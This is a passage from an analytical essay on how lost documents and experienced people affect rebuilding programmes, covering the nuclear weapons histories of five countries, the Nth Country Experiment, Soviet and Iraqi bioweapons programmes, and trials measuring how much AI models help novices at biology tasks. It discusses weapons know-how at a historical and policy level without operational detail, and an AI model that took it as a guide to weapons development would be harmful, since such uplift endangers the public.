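With these, the inspectors could reconstruct the uranium's history. They concluded that all the highly enriched uranium supplied for the weapons had been returned. They also compared the enrichment plant's declared output with the uranium fed into it. Their first calculation showed an apparent discrepancy, but after they talked further with officials and reviewed the plant's records again, it shrank to within the normal uncertainty of such data.

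For other parts of the work, there were no records to check. The programme had never kept records of the natural and depleted uranium that went into its experimental devices, because the staff regarded it as ordinary metal of little value. It also had no record of how the staff took apart the demonstration device.

The inspectors also had to decide when a component counted as destroyed. One of their tests was that restoring it would be no faster or cheaper than redesigning or rebuilding it. This measures destruction by the time and money it adds for anyone who wants the component back. By that standard, destroying a document achieves little if a former employee can write it out again in a week. The inspectors applied the same reasoning to what was left, and recommended destroying revealing photographs, drawings and parts immediately and the archive records after three months.

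Nobody can say how long the destruction would have delayed a new South African programme, because no later government tried to start one. The machine tools survived and went to commercial use, and the Carnegie Endowment (2004) estimated that the country still had about 330 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, under IAEA inspection. People also kept their knowledge. Nic von Wielligh had worked on producing the bomb material from 1975 and later helped to dismantle the weapons and present the evidence to inspectors. He then wrote the programme's history, *The Bomb*, with Lydia von Wielligh-Steyn.

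Some documents from South Africa's nuclear weapons programme also survived. Harris writes in *South Africa Nuclear Weapons and Secrecy* that researchers have found traces in unlikely places, and argues that officials must have kept some papers to manage what remained of the programme. The country's Truth and Reconciliation Commission similarly found that the government's wider destruction of its records was huge and systematic but missed many crucial documents, including Cabinet minutes.

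Historians probably lost more than a would-be bomb-maker did. Harris lists open questions, including exactly when the government decided to acquire the weapons and whether fear of a black government inheriting them helped to end the programme. Inspectors could weigh uranium and compare the amount with the accounts, but they could not measure motives. Learning those would require surviving papers or testimony from the officials, many of whom believe they are still bound to secrecy.

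### The Saturn V plans

The plans for the Saturn V, the rocket that carried astronauts to the Moon, were kept on microfilm at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, according to Paul Shawcross, a NASA official quoted in Michael Paine's Space.com article *Saturn 5 Blueprints Safely in Storage* (2000). Shawcross wrote that a federal archive in Georgia held another 2,900 cubic feet of Saturn documents, enough to fill about two shipping containers, and that the company that built the engines had kept volumes of notes on them. He was correcting a popular story that NASA had lost or thrown away the plans and so could not build another Saturn V. The planetary scientist John Lewis had helped to spread that story in his 1996 book *Mining the Sky*.

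Shawcross thought a new Saturn V would face different obstacles, because nobody still made components of 1960s design and NASA had converted the launch pads for the space shuttle. The plans alone would not have been enough to rebuild the engines. Young engineers at Marshall who studied the rocket's F-1 engine in 2012 and 2013 had the drawings, but workers had built each engine by hand and made adjustments that the drawings left out. As Lee Hutchinson reported for Ars Technica in *How NASA brought the monstrous F-1 "moon rocket" engine back to life* (2013), the team took a stored engine apart, scanned the pieces in 3D, and fired one section of it on a test stand in January 2013.

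### Working back from a surviving product

AI systems now quickly do something similar with software. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into the machine code that customers receive, usually dropping the programmers' comments and many of the names they chose. Companies sometimes lose the source code or never release it. Rebuilding it from a finished video game used to take volunteer teams years. By October 2026 hobbyists were doing it with AI, and that month the site decomp.dev announced that it would close because AI had broken the community side of the work, according to 404 Media's *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (October 2026).

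TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (October 2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because a computer can check the result against the original. An agent can guess the source code for one small piece of the game, compile it, and compare the output with the same piece of the original, byte by byte. The agent can use any mismatch to guide its next guess, without an expert having to look at it.

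In the same month, an AI model recovered a lost fact about American cryptography. The National Security Agency had supplied the "seed" numbers behind several widely used elliptic-curve standards, adopted in 2000, without explaining where they came from, and some people suspected a back door. Human searchers had followed an employee's mistaken recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. Anthropic's model worked out in under half an hour that an ordinary random number generator, started from the clock, had produced them, according to the company's announcement, *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026). Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result.

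The published seeds made this possible, because anyone with a theory of how they were generated could test whether it produced the same numbers. A clock that counts in seconds gives only about 32 million possible starting points per year, which a computer can try very quickly. The seeds are so long that a wrong theory would practically never produce one by chance, so a match confirms the theory.

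The time it takes to test a guess can matter more than the number of guesses. Suppose a lost method is one of 10,000 possibilities. If each test takes a second, a computer can try them all in under three hours. If each takes a week, trying them one after another would take 192 years, so people have to use judgement to choose which to try, and they lack that judgement once the experts have gone. Tests were slow for Fogbank because each attempt meant making a batch. The United States had also stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so nobody could try the result in an explosion. Glasgow's sapphire readings came faster but were ambiguous, because any of several faults could have caused a low figure.

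A perfect match also recovers only what is in the product. Rebuilt source code makes the game run, but it does not show why the programmers chose one approach over another or what they tried and abandoned, which anyone making a sequel would want to know. Working out how an AI model was trained is harder still, because testing a guess means training another model. Smaller trial runs could rule out many guesses, but even the right method rarely produces exactly the same weights twice, so researchers could not rely on a byte-for-byte match to confirm it.

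## What nuclear weapons programmes show about documents and experience

Five countries tested their first atomic bomb between 1945 and 1964, and each began with a different mix of documents and experienced people. Comparing them gives some idea of how much the documents and the experience each helped, although the countries also differed in money, raw materials and determination.

MacKenzie and Spinardi drew on this history for their 1995 article on uninventing nuclear weapons, which MacKenzie reprinted with light editing in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

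### The argument for uninvention

So many copies of the relevant textbooks, reports and data exist that only a social catastrophe could erase them all. But skills fade without practice, and they disappear if the people who have them retire without training anyone. If making nuclear weapons depends on such skills, a country that stopped for long enough would have a full archive but nobody who could use it properly. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggested that two generations might be long enough. The country could still make the weapons again, but it would have to reinvent part of the work, and they saw no reason in principle why that should be easier than inventing it the first time. They made the same argument in The Independent that year, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

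The argument depends on whether the work needs skills that nobody has written down. Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first bombs, suggests it does. In May 1942 its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought that "three experienced men and perhaps an equal number of younger ones" could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory allowed for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. Most of the physics was already known when it opened in 1943. The unexpected work was largely practical, such as learning to shape materials that nobody had handled before.

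MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories. The staff described design as a matter of judgement, which a good physicist needed five years to learn well enough to be useful and perhaps ten to learn fully. One had tried to write it all down in a classified textbook but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic". The designers' computer programs left out some of the physics, and they considered a prediction pretty good if the test result came within 25 per cent of it. One interviewee estimated that the United States had only about fifty good designers in the late 1980s.

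Judgement had slipped during an earlier pause, when the United States voluntarily stopped nuclear tests for three years from 1958. Interviewees remembered that people came to trust their calculations more, especially younger staff after some older colleagues had left. When testing resumed, one test showed that they had severely underestimated how ageing affected the weapons. The calculations might have been just as wrong without the pause, but somebody would probably have found out sooner.

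Many of the interviewees had a reason to stress judgement. They opposed a permanent ban on testing, and a ban would look less risky if computers could replace experience. But colleagues who supported a ban did not deny that judgement mattered, and neither did the laboratories' computer specialists, who might have been expected to. A more serious weakness is that almost all the interviewees had worked on highly refined weapons with little margin for error, so their experience may not apply to simpler ones.

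### Five programmes compared

MacKenzie and Spinardi's dates for the five programmes are below, with what each country had from an earlier one.

| Country | Start | First test | Years taken | Documents | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | None | None |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | Detailed stolen description of an American bomb | None |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | A manual written from memory | Los Alamos veterans |
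| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No known design | Some who had worked on materials, none on design |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | Some Soviet data | None, though the Soviet Union trained its engineers |

The Soviet Union came closest to having documents without experience. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British group at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the bomb that the United States later dropped on Nagasaki. No Soviet scientist had worked at Los Alamos, and nobody from Los Alamos joined the Soviet project. Its chief designer, Yuli Khariton, decided that copying the American bomb was safest. He later said that Fuchs's information "did not lessen substantially the volume of experimental work", because his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments. Officials questioned why he needed as many as 70 people, but he ended up needing many times that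 number.

Some of this repetition came from secrecy and distrust rather than from gaps in the documents. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018), the historian David Holloway explained that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not tell most of his staff where his information came from. Many of them assumed that another Soviet group was working on the same problem, and Kurchatov gained a reputation for remarkable intuition. In *Why spy?*, the historian Wellerstein (2015) points out that the Soviets did not fully trust the stolen material. A country recovering its own lost archive would have less reason to check every figure.

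The documents were most useful for deciding which approaches to pursue. In 1944 Los Alamos discovered that plutonium from reactors behaved differently from the tiny samples it had studied earlier, and it had to abandon one of its designs. Fuchs reported the problem before the Soviets had any plutonium of their own to measure, so they avoided pursuing the same failed design. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that the information let the Soviets try fewer approaches at once, though Holloway says that the Soviet Union, like the United States, pursued every approach.

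Holloway believed that espionage had cut "months or even years" from the Soviet programme, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). A 1994 newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists put the time saved at about two years, "according to some estimates". Wellerstein doubts that anyone can estimate it well, because the Soviets redid the work themselves. If two years is right, the project would have taken six years without the spies instead of four.

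Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos but few of their written records, which they had left behind under an agreement with the Americans. In 1946 an American law ended the collaboration. The scientists wrote a manual from memory, hoping to avoid repeating "all the laborious Los Alamos work". Fuchs was especially helpful because he had taken some papers with him and remembered the project very well from spying on it for Moscow.

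The British veterans of Los Alamos could list the bomb's parts and explain how it worked, but they had not taken part in everything there. They knew what the finished parts should be like but not how to make them, and they had to repeat the experiments whose results they had left behind. In 1944 British planners had expected all atomic research, including reactors, to need fewer than 400 staff. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of whom worked on weapons. The British also changed the design twice, the first time because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a complete bomb on board. So Britain ended up making a different bomb, even though it wanted a copy and had people who had worked on the original.

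Britain relied more on experienced people and the Soviet Union more on documents, and Britain took a year longer to build a bomb. We would expect the opposite if experienced people were worth far more than documents. But Britain also had less money for nuclear material, and other government departments were reluctant to release skilled staff, so the comparison doesn't show whether people or documents were worth more.

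France is further evidence that neither documents nor experience was decisive. As far as MacKenzie and Spinardi could find, it had no earlier design to copy, and the French physicists who took part in the wartime project had not designed weapons. It still took about as long as Britain, perhaps helped by several more years of published research. China took longest. The Soviet Union promised it a prototype in 1957 but broke the promise. The Chinese remembered the Soviet weapons designers who came to advise them as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the advisers left in 1960, they shredded their papers poorly, and the Chinese could still read and use some of them.

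All four later countries succeeded with their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this counts against the strongest form of their argument, because a team short of essential skills ought to fail more often. But nuclear material was so expensive that each country had good reason to prepare thoroughly before using any. The missing experience would then have added years of preparation rather than caused a failed test.

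### When the nuclear material was already there

All of these countries had to produce nuclear material as well as design a bomb, so the dates don't show how long the design work took. The Livermore laboratory in California, which the American government set up in September 1952 to compete with Los Alamos, is better evidence of that because it could use the American stock of material. Its cleared staff could also read the Los Alamos documents. But few of them had designed a nuclear weapon, and the two laboratories got on badly, so it was not always easy to learn from Los Alamos staff in person.

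Livermore's first two tests, in the spring of 1953, were failures. The first did not destroy the tower that held the device. Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, produced less than a tenth of the expected yield. The laboratory had its first success in March 1955, two and a half years after it opened.

Inexperience was only part of the reason. Livermore had deliberately chosen designs that Los Alamos had not tried, whereas a laboratory that only wanted a working bomb would have copied a proven one. A rich organisation with good documents, plenty of material and few experienced people would therefore probably need less than two and a half years.

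Pakistan's experience suggests that a poorer country might still need years to make use of a detailed bomb design. American officials said China had given Pakistan such a design, for a bomb that had already worked in a test. Pakistan reportedly took several years to master part of it. One official remarked that having the recipe "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Dennis, relying on news reports, says China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs. He thinks the gift did very little to speed Pakistan up. The programme was secret, so outsiders cannot check this well.

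### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 Livermore tried to find out how far a newcomer could get with published information. American analysts had begun calling the next, unknown nuclear state the "Nth country" after France's first test in 1960. The laboratory chose two physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to act as that country's scientists. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left in 1966.

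The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that publishes declassified records, has released the parts of the project's papers that the government allows. The physicists had to produce a "credible nuclear weapons design", powerful enough that a few such weapons would give a small country more influence abroad. They could use unclassified literature and the laboratory's computers. They had to submit questions to the supervising committee in writing, in case a member's facial expression gave something away.

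The laboratory expected the work to take one year. The team finished its final draft in December 1966, after more than two and a half years and about three person-years of work. It staged a "hypothetical test" the following April. Dobson and Selden then spent months briefing government agencies before they learned whether the design would have worked. James Frank, a veteran weapons designer at Livermore, told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the order of Hiroshima.

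The report caused a stir when it became widely known in 2003. *Weekly Document 8* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes it as an official study, by then more than thirty years old, which had concluded that there were essentially no secrets left in designing nuclear weapons. The result is strong evidence that missing documents would not have stopped capable physicists in the 1960s. However, Frank doubted that just any three physicists would have succeeded, and said that these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. They also worked inside a weapons laboratory and noted possible security leaks there, but censors have blacked out those notes.

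The team may have taken longer than it needed to. It chose the harder of two types of bomb, partly because the problem was more interesting. Two reviewers at the laboratory observed that a real government might care more about quick results than about an interesting problem.

But nobody made the device or any of the material for it. The team assumed its imaginary country already had the factories and workshops it would need. An appendix put the cost of typical facilities for making the nuclear material at $60 million, with several hundred people to run them. An experienced designer also judged the design, and a country new to nuclear weapons would not have one. The physicists believed their design was credible without a test. A real government would have had to take their word for it, pay for a long programme of experiments, or test a device.

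The three physicists' paper design roughly supported Oppenheimer's guess that a handful of people could solve the theoretical problems. Unlike the people at Los Alamos, they knew that a bomb could work and had twenty years of later publications to read. Most of the 3,000 people at Los Alamos did work that the experiment left out.

### What else set the pace

The Soviet Union's biggest problem was finding uranium. The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that an American-led trust controlled 97 per cent of the known supply. In August 1945 the Soviet government did not know where it would get its own. That spring, Khariton and a colleague had found a hundred tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov reckoned that this alone saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Later, problems with the first plutonium production reactor closed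 it for a year. Kurchatov's original target date for a bomb had been 1947.

When two parts of a project run side by side, the project finishes when the slower one does. Suppose producing the material takes four years and designing the bomb takes three. A loss of documents that adds one year to the design work then causes no delay, and one that adds two years delays the bomb by a year. The late opening of the Fogbank plant hid the effect of lost knowledge in the same way. If the supply of uranium and plutonium held up the Soviet bomb, better design instructions would have done little to bring the test forward.

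But producing the material also takes know-how. Wellerstein notes that the Soviets had some stolen information on the production processes but had to work out most of the details themselves. A year's delay caused by a faulty reactor may therefore be partly due to inexperience. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that the record does not separate the time spent designing a weapon from the time spent producing the material, and say that this rules out any conclusion of the form "it takes x months or years to design a nuclear weapon".

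Political will varied as much as knowledge did. According to official figures, more than 600,000 people worked on the Soviet project in some capacity in 1951, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Some of the miners were prisoners, and very few were set free, according to a review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books. Stalin could impose this on a country that had just lost 26 or 27 million people in the war.

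General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, did not allow for that. In the autumn of 1945 he estimated that a rival would need anywhere from 5 to 20 years. Gordin found that people with the most access to secret information tended to give the longest estimates, and that the shorter ones were closer to the truth, though almost all were too long. In September 1948 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet test came within a year of that estimate. People who have just finished a hard job may be too aware of its difficulties to imagine someone else overcoming them quickly.

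### Knowing that it can be done

Every country after the first also knew that a bomb could work. A report by British physicists, which concluded that a bomb was feasible, reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, apparently suspected a trick. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942 and turned it into a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. The bombing persuaded him when a well-argued report had not, though by then the war was also over and he had people to spare.

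Successful tests also encouraged other countries that had thought they could not build a bomb. Until Britain tested one in 1952, many people in France believed that only a superpower could do it. China's test in 1964 had a similar effect on developing countries.

The time countries took to get from their first atomic test to their first hydrogen bomb gives a rough indication of how much it helps to know that something is possible. The United States took seven years, partly because of doubts about whether the early designs could work. The Soviet Union took four years, Britain five and China three, although France took eight. These later countries knew a hydrogen bomb was possible, but they also had their own experienced bomb designers by then, so that knowledge can't fully explain why most of them were faster.

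MacKenzie and Spinardi's first reason for not overstating the effect of lost skills is the existence proof. Another is that useful skills survive in related work, such as civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives. In Dennis's example from the original project, many American physicists of the 1930s had learned to solder and to diagnose faulty radio valves as a hobby. MacKenzie and Spinardi also could not rule out a simpler route to a crude weapon, since nobody is known to have tried one.

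Buying modern equipment is of limited help without enough skilled people. Iraq bought advanced machines from Western companies and collected a great deal of published research, but its programme, which began in the mid-1970s, had not produced a bomb by 1991. The shortage of skilled people was its main weakness, though Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 had also pushed the programme towards a harder way of producing material for a bomb.

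Later writers, including Dennis, have mostly kept the argument about delay but put less weight on forgetting. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats fading skills as one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with breaking up its materials and institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people. MacKenzie and Spinardi had already moved some way towards this view by including control of nuclear material and a change in what governments want among their conditions for uninvention.

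### How much of the delay came from missing knowledge

Gordin points out that no country has built its first bomb faster than the United States did, although every later country knew a bomb was possible and several had documents or other help. This is the best evidence for MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that later countries have to reinvent much of the work. It does not show that the work was equally hard for them, because few had comparable industry or money.

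The stolen documents probably saved the Soviet Union between a few months and two years. The lower end is more likely if the supply of fissile material determined the date of the first test, unless the spies' information also greatly sped up its production.

Livermore's two and a half years is the most useful estimate of the delay caused by missing experience, though it is probably high. A nuclear state that lost its designers but kept its factories, material and archive would be in roughly Livermore's position, so its delay might be one or two years. If it also lost the factories and material, it would be closer to the Soviet Union's position in 1945 and would need at least four years, much of it for mining and construction. Neither estimate covers a halt of two generations, because no country has stopped for that long and then tried to restart.

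## Know-how in biological weapons programmes

The researchers who have studied real biological weapons programmes most closely found that they were slow and expensive, and they mostly blame inexperience and bad organisation. Many officials and commentators have expected such programmes to be quick and cheap because they need no mines or reactors. In a nuclear programme, much of the delay that missing know-how would cause is hard to see, because producing uranium or plutonium takes years anyway.

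Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University studied the subject for more than a decade, including two years of fieldwork in Kazakhstan. Her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares five programmes. One of her examples of how much a publication can leave out is an influenza study that took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but became an eight-page article. Egert repeats the example in a review of the book (Eden, Egert and colleagues 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*).

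She explains her reasoning in a later article, *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. A written procedure leaves out unwritten skill. It also describes work in one laboratory, so people elsewhere have to adapt it. When a team splits up, its members keep their individual skills, but what they knew together tends to disappear. An organisation could therefore lose know-how just by reassigning its employees, even if none of them leave.

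Kathleen Vogel came to a similar view after studying a former Soviet plant in Kazakhstan. She writes in *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development* that making a biological weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". The two researchers have worked together closely, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent researchers would be. Revill and Jefferson, in *Tacit Knowledge and the Biological Weapons Regime* (2014), agree that discussions of these programmes often neglect unwritten skill, but think information and communications technology has eroded part of it.

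### Three programmes

According to Smithson (2025), in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs*, the Soviet programme had about 65,000 staff in 40 to 50 facilities. In 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev approved another five-year plan costing a billion dollars.

The transfer of a weapon from a Russian institute to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, for production was close to an experiment on how much know-how documents can convey. The institute, which had designed the weapon, sent samples and extensive written instructions, but the staff at Stepnogorsk could not make the weapon from these. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, they filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them. They then needed three more years of tests to adapt the process to their site. The whole transfer took five years, and the product still differed from the original.

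Missing knowledge caused only part of that delay. *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999) reports that construction of the plant began only in 1982. It had 350 employees in 1984 and about 800 by 1991. Specialists from another Russian site moved there between 1984 and 1987, and the plant got its result in 1988. So Stepnogorsk was still hiring and taking in experienced people for much of the five years. It took perhaps two years for the specialists to supply what the documents had left out. The other three years are more surprising, because by then the staff had the documents, the samples and the specialists' help.

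Iraq had less time and money. The political scientist Jacques Hymans recounts in the roundtable that it started with a reasonably strong scientific base, but the regime soon removed the professional scientists from the programme because it wanted firm supporters of the ruling Ba'ath Party. Those scientists were still in the country, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley counts the programme as a failure.

The biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult without state backing, also failed. The cult too favoured loyalty over qualifications, and it moved its biological work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security. According to Egert's summary of the book, it lost know-how in the move, as the Soviet Union had on a far larger scale.

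Hymans complains that the book never defines success. In nuclear history, the first test explosion roughly marks success, but biological programmes have no equivalent. The omission matters most for Iraq. Smithson reports that United Nations inspectors forced Iraq to admit that it had made biological agents and put them into weapons, and a programme can get that far without giving an army anything useful.

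Hymans also asks how the Soviet programme produced such large quantities of biological agents if it was as badly organised as the book says. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley credits the country's long history of relevant scientific research. Hymans suggests that the programme was so big and fragmented that its scientists could avoid some of Moscow's interference, while those in Iraq's small programme could not avoid Saddam Hussein's. The three programmes differed in size, money and politics, so nobody can tell from them how many years experience alone saved.

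### Colleagues who may not talk

Secrecy can have the same effect as a resignation, because scientists cannot get help from experts they are not allowed to speak to. Smithson interviewed more than a hundred scientists from the Soviet programme. When they joined, managers told them not to talk to people in neighbouring laboratories. The programme had four levels of clearance. Scientists were told at the second level that their work was for defence, and did not learn until the third that it was for attack. Few ever knew about all the work in their own institute.

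Where rules stopped scientists from discussing their work, one who was stuck would often have had no way of finding out that a colleague nearby had solved the same problem. Such rules also make the loss greater when someone leaves, because the remaining colleagues may not know what that person was working on. But an organisation can quickly regain the use of knowledge its staff still hold by letting them talk to each other.

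Hidden programmes sometimes also destroy their own records. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that the mere prospect of an inspection or a police visit can lead a programme to pause work, move its equipment and perhaps destroy documents. She thinks that moving was itself damaging for Aum.

### Buying a skill instead of learning it

Since the Soviet transfer in the 1980s, biologists have tried hard to make their work depend less on personal skill. Synthetic biology, which emerged at the start of this century, has the stated aim of making biology easier to engineer. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* (Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos, 2014) quotes an article that called the field "a sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge in bioengineering".

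There is a good argument that kits, machines and commercial services have partly removed the need for hands-on laboratory skill. Whoever designs a kit has already made most of the mistakes a beginner would make, and has changed the kit to prevent them. A machine can repeat the same movement all day without an operator who has unusual manual skill. A company that sells a laboratory service gives customers the result without their needing to know how to produce it. If a team loses someone whose skill a company now sells, the delay may be only a few days' wait for a delivery, whereas a historian studying a case from 1985 might have estimated a year for the same loss.

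In *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014), Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris challenge the idea that biology is becoming easy for outsiders. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that people have made similar predictions about each new technology since the 1980s. In her view, a new tool usually helps with one stage of a project, but somebody still has to fit the stages together.

Both sides could be right, because a programme's finishing date depends on its slowest part, as it did with bomb designs and the material for them. Suppose a team needs ten skills, which different members can learn at the same time, and the hardest takes three years. Buying the six easiest would save money and reduce the number of people needed, but the team would still take three years. Buying the hardest would save two years if the next hardest takes one. Old cases therefore probably overstate the delays that similar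 losses would cause now, though by less than the number of skills for sale might suggest.

### AI models as a source of experience

An AI model might replace some experience that no company sells, because it can answer questions about a laboratory's particular problem. Researchers have tested this with written questions and in laboratory experiments.

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, covers practical problems in virus laboratories. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of practical knowledge rather than of the ability to carry out a whole project. In the version that report describes, 172 of the 279 questions need an image. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 per cent of expert virologists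 on questions in their own specialties. By this measure, a model available in early 2025 could already give much of the advice that a laboratory's most experienced member would give.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether novices could use such knowledge. They gave eight sets of computer-based biology problems to people with little or no experience of complex experiments. Some could use several AI models, and the others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had only the internet, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. Only ten people did all the written and multiple-choice problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

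The models often scored higher on their own than the novices did when using them. Some novices must have rejected good answers or failed to ask for them.

Earlier models had helped much less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of this research, cites an OpenAI evaluation with 100 participants. In that evaluation, GPT-4 gave at most a slight advantage over the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant.

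### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to have the internet without AI. Everyone worked for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. Their only training was in safety and, before the groups were separated, in how to use AI. The judges did not know who had used AI.

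The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent), a difference that could easily be chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Using one statistical model for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

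The trial can't rule out a useful effect. Its designers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to complete the core tasks. So few participants succeeded that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The results do make a fourfold gain like the one on computer-based problems unlikely, at least for beginners using those models. The trial also left out obtaining supplies, setting up a laboratory and joining the tasks into one project, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects much of the difficulty to lie in those steps.

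The internet group's results support the argument that some skills have become easier to learn. In that group, 55 per cent managed one routine task with no mentor and no AI, although the researchers had expected it to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. In the AI group, 69 per cent managed it, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. A video can show how an experienced person holds a tool or what a healthy sample looks like, which is some of the knowledge Revill and Jefferson had in mind.

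### Why a high score may not help at the bench

Whoever writes a test question has already done part of the expert's job by noticing that something is wrong, picking out the relevant facts and describing them in the right technical terms. A beginner at the bench has to do all that, then judge the answer and carry it out by hand.

Suppose a beginner notices a problem 70 per cent of the time and describes it well enough 70 per cent of the time, the model's advice is right 90 per cent of the time, and the beginner carries it out correctly 60 per cent of the time. If these chances are independent, the problem gets solved about 26 per cent of the time. A perfect model would raise that only to 29 per cent. Teaching the beginner to notice every problem would raise it to 38 per cent.

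The models in the trial were right less than 90 per cent of the time, however. Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and their laboratory notebooks, and found that the models had often given wrong advice. One task began with a choice that people could make entirely on a computer. The original study counted 56 participants in the AI group as having chosen correctly. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) finished the task, which suggested that the others lacked hands-on skill. But the notebooks showed that, in their last attempt, only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the bench may have been as high as 41 per cent.

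People who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench, so the other participants would probably not have reached 41 per cent even with good advice. But some of what looked like missing tacit knowledge was simply error, which better models can correct. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Repeating the trial today might well show a larger effect.

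Current models are still weak at deciding what to do next. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) built *LabBench* from 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics. They gave AI agents the records that the researchers had at the time and asked for the next experiment. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria, which were based on the laboratory's own decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well, and they did much better with one-sentence hints, which showed that they already had the knowledge they needed. The laboratory's choice may not always have been the only good one, and each agent tried each task only once. But if one sentence can help that much, an experienced colleague may be useful mainly for knowing which fact matters.

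Designers of AI tests are trying to make their questions more like ordinary laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because older tests often use the tidy images that scientists select for their papers. Hall reports in Scientific American's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

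### Losing an expert when a model can answer

Losing an expert delays a project less if a model can answer the questions the expert would have answered. Suppose losing a laboratory's best technician would delay a project by twelve months, eight because nobody can answer questions and four because someone else has to learn the manual skill. A model that removed three quarters of the eight-month delay would cut the total to six months. Even a model that removed all of it would leave a four-month delay, unless its advice also made the manual skill quicker to learn.

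The trials with novices probably understate this benefit for an organisation that keeps some of its experienced staff. Those staff already have the manual skills, and they can describe a problem properly and recognise a bad answer.

But models learn mostly from published work, so they can replace knowledge that is common in a field much better than knowledge that only one organisation had. When the Glasgow physicists were struggling with their sapphire, a good model might have suggested a shorter thread. They could not have learned from it that the crystal was worse than Chekhov had said, because that was recorded only in the Moscow notebooks. A model would also have lacked the information that Fogbank needed its impurity.

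A model could answer more of these local questions if it could read the organisation's own notebooks and messages. Records that survived an expert's departure would then be more useful than they were to the staff at Stepnogorsk, and losing both the records and the expert would do more harm. In work done entirely on computers, including most AI research, almost none of the delay comes from manual skill, so models should be able to replace more of what an absent expert did.

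## What happens to research when scientists die or are dismissed

Economists have measured the effect of losing scientists most cleanly by studying sudden deaths, which leave everything else in place. They have also studied dismissals unrelated to the scientists' research, although a dismissed scientist may keep working elsewhere.

### How a death becomes an experiment

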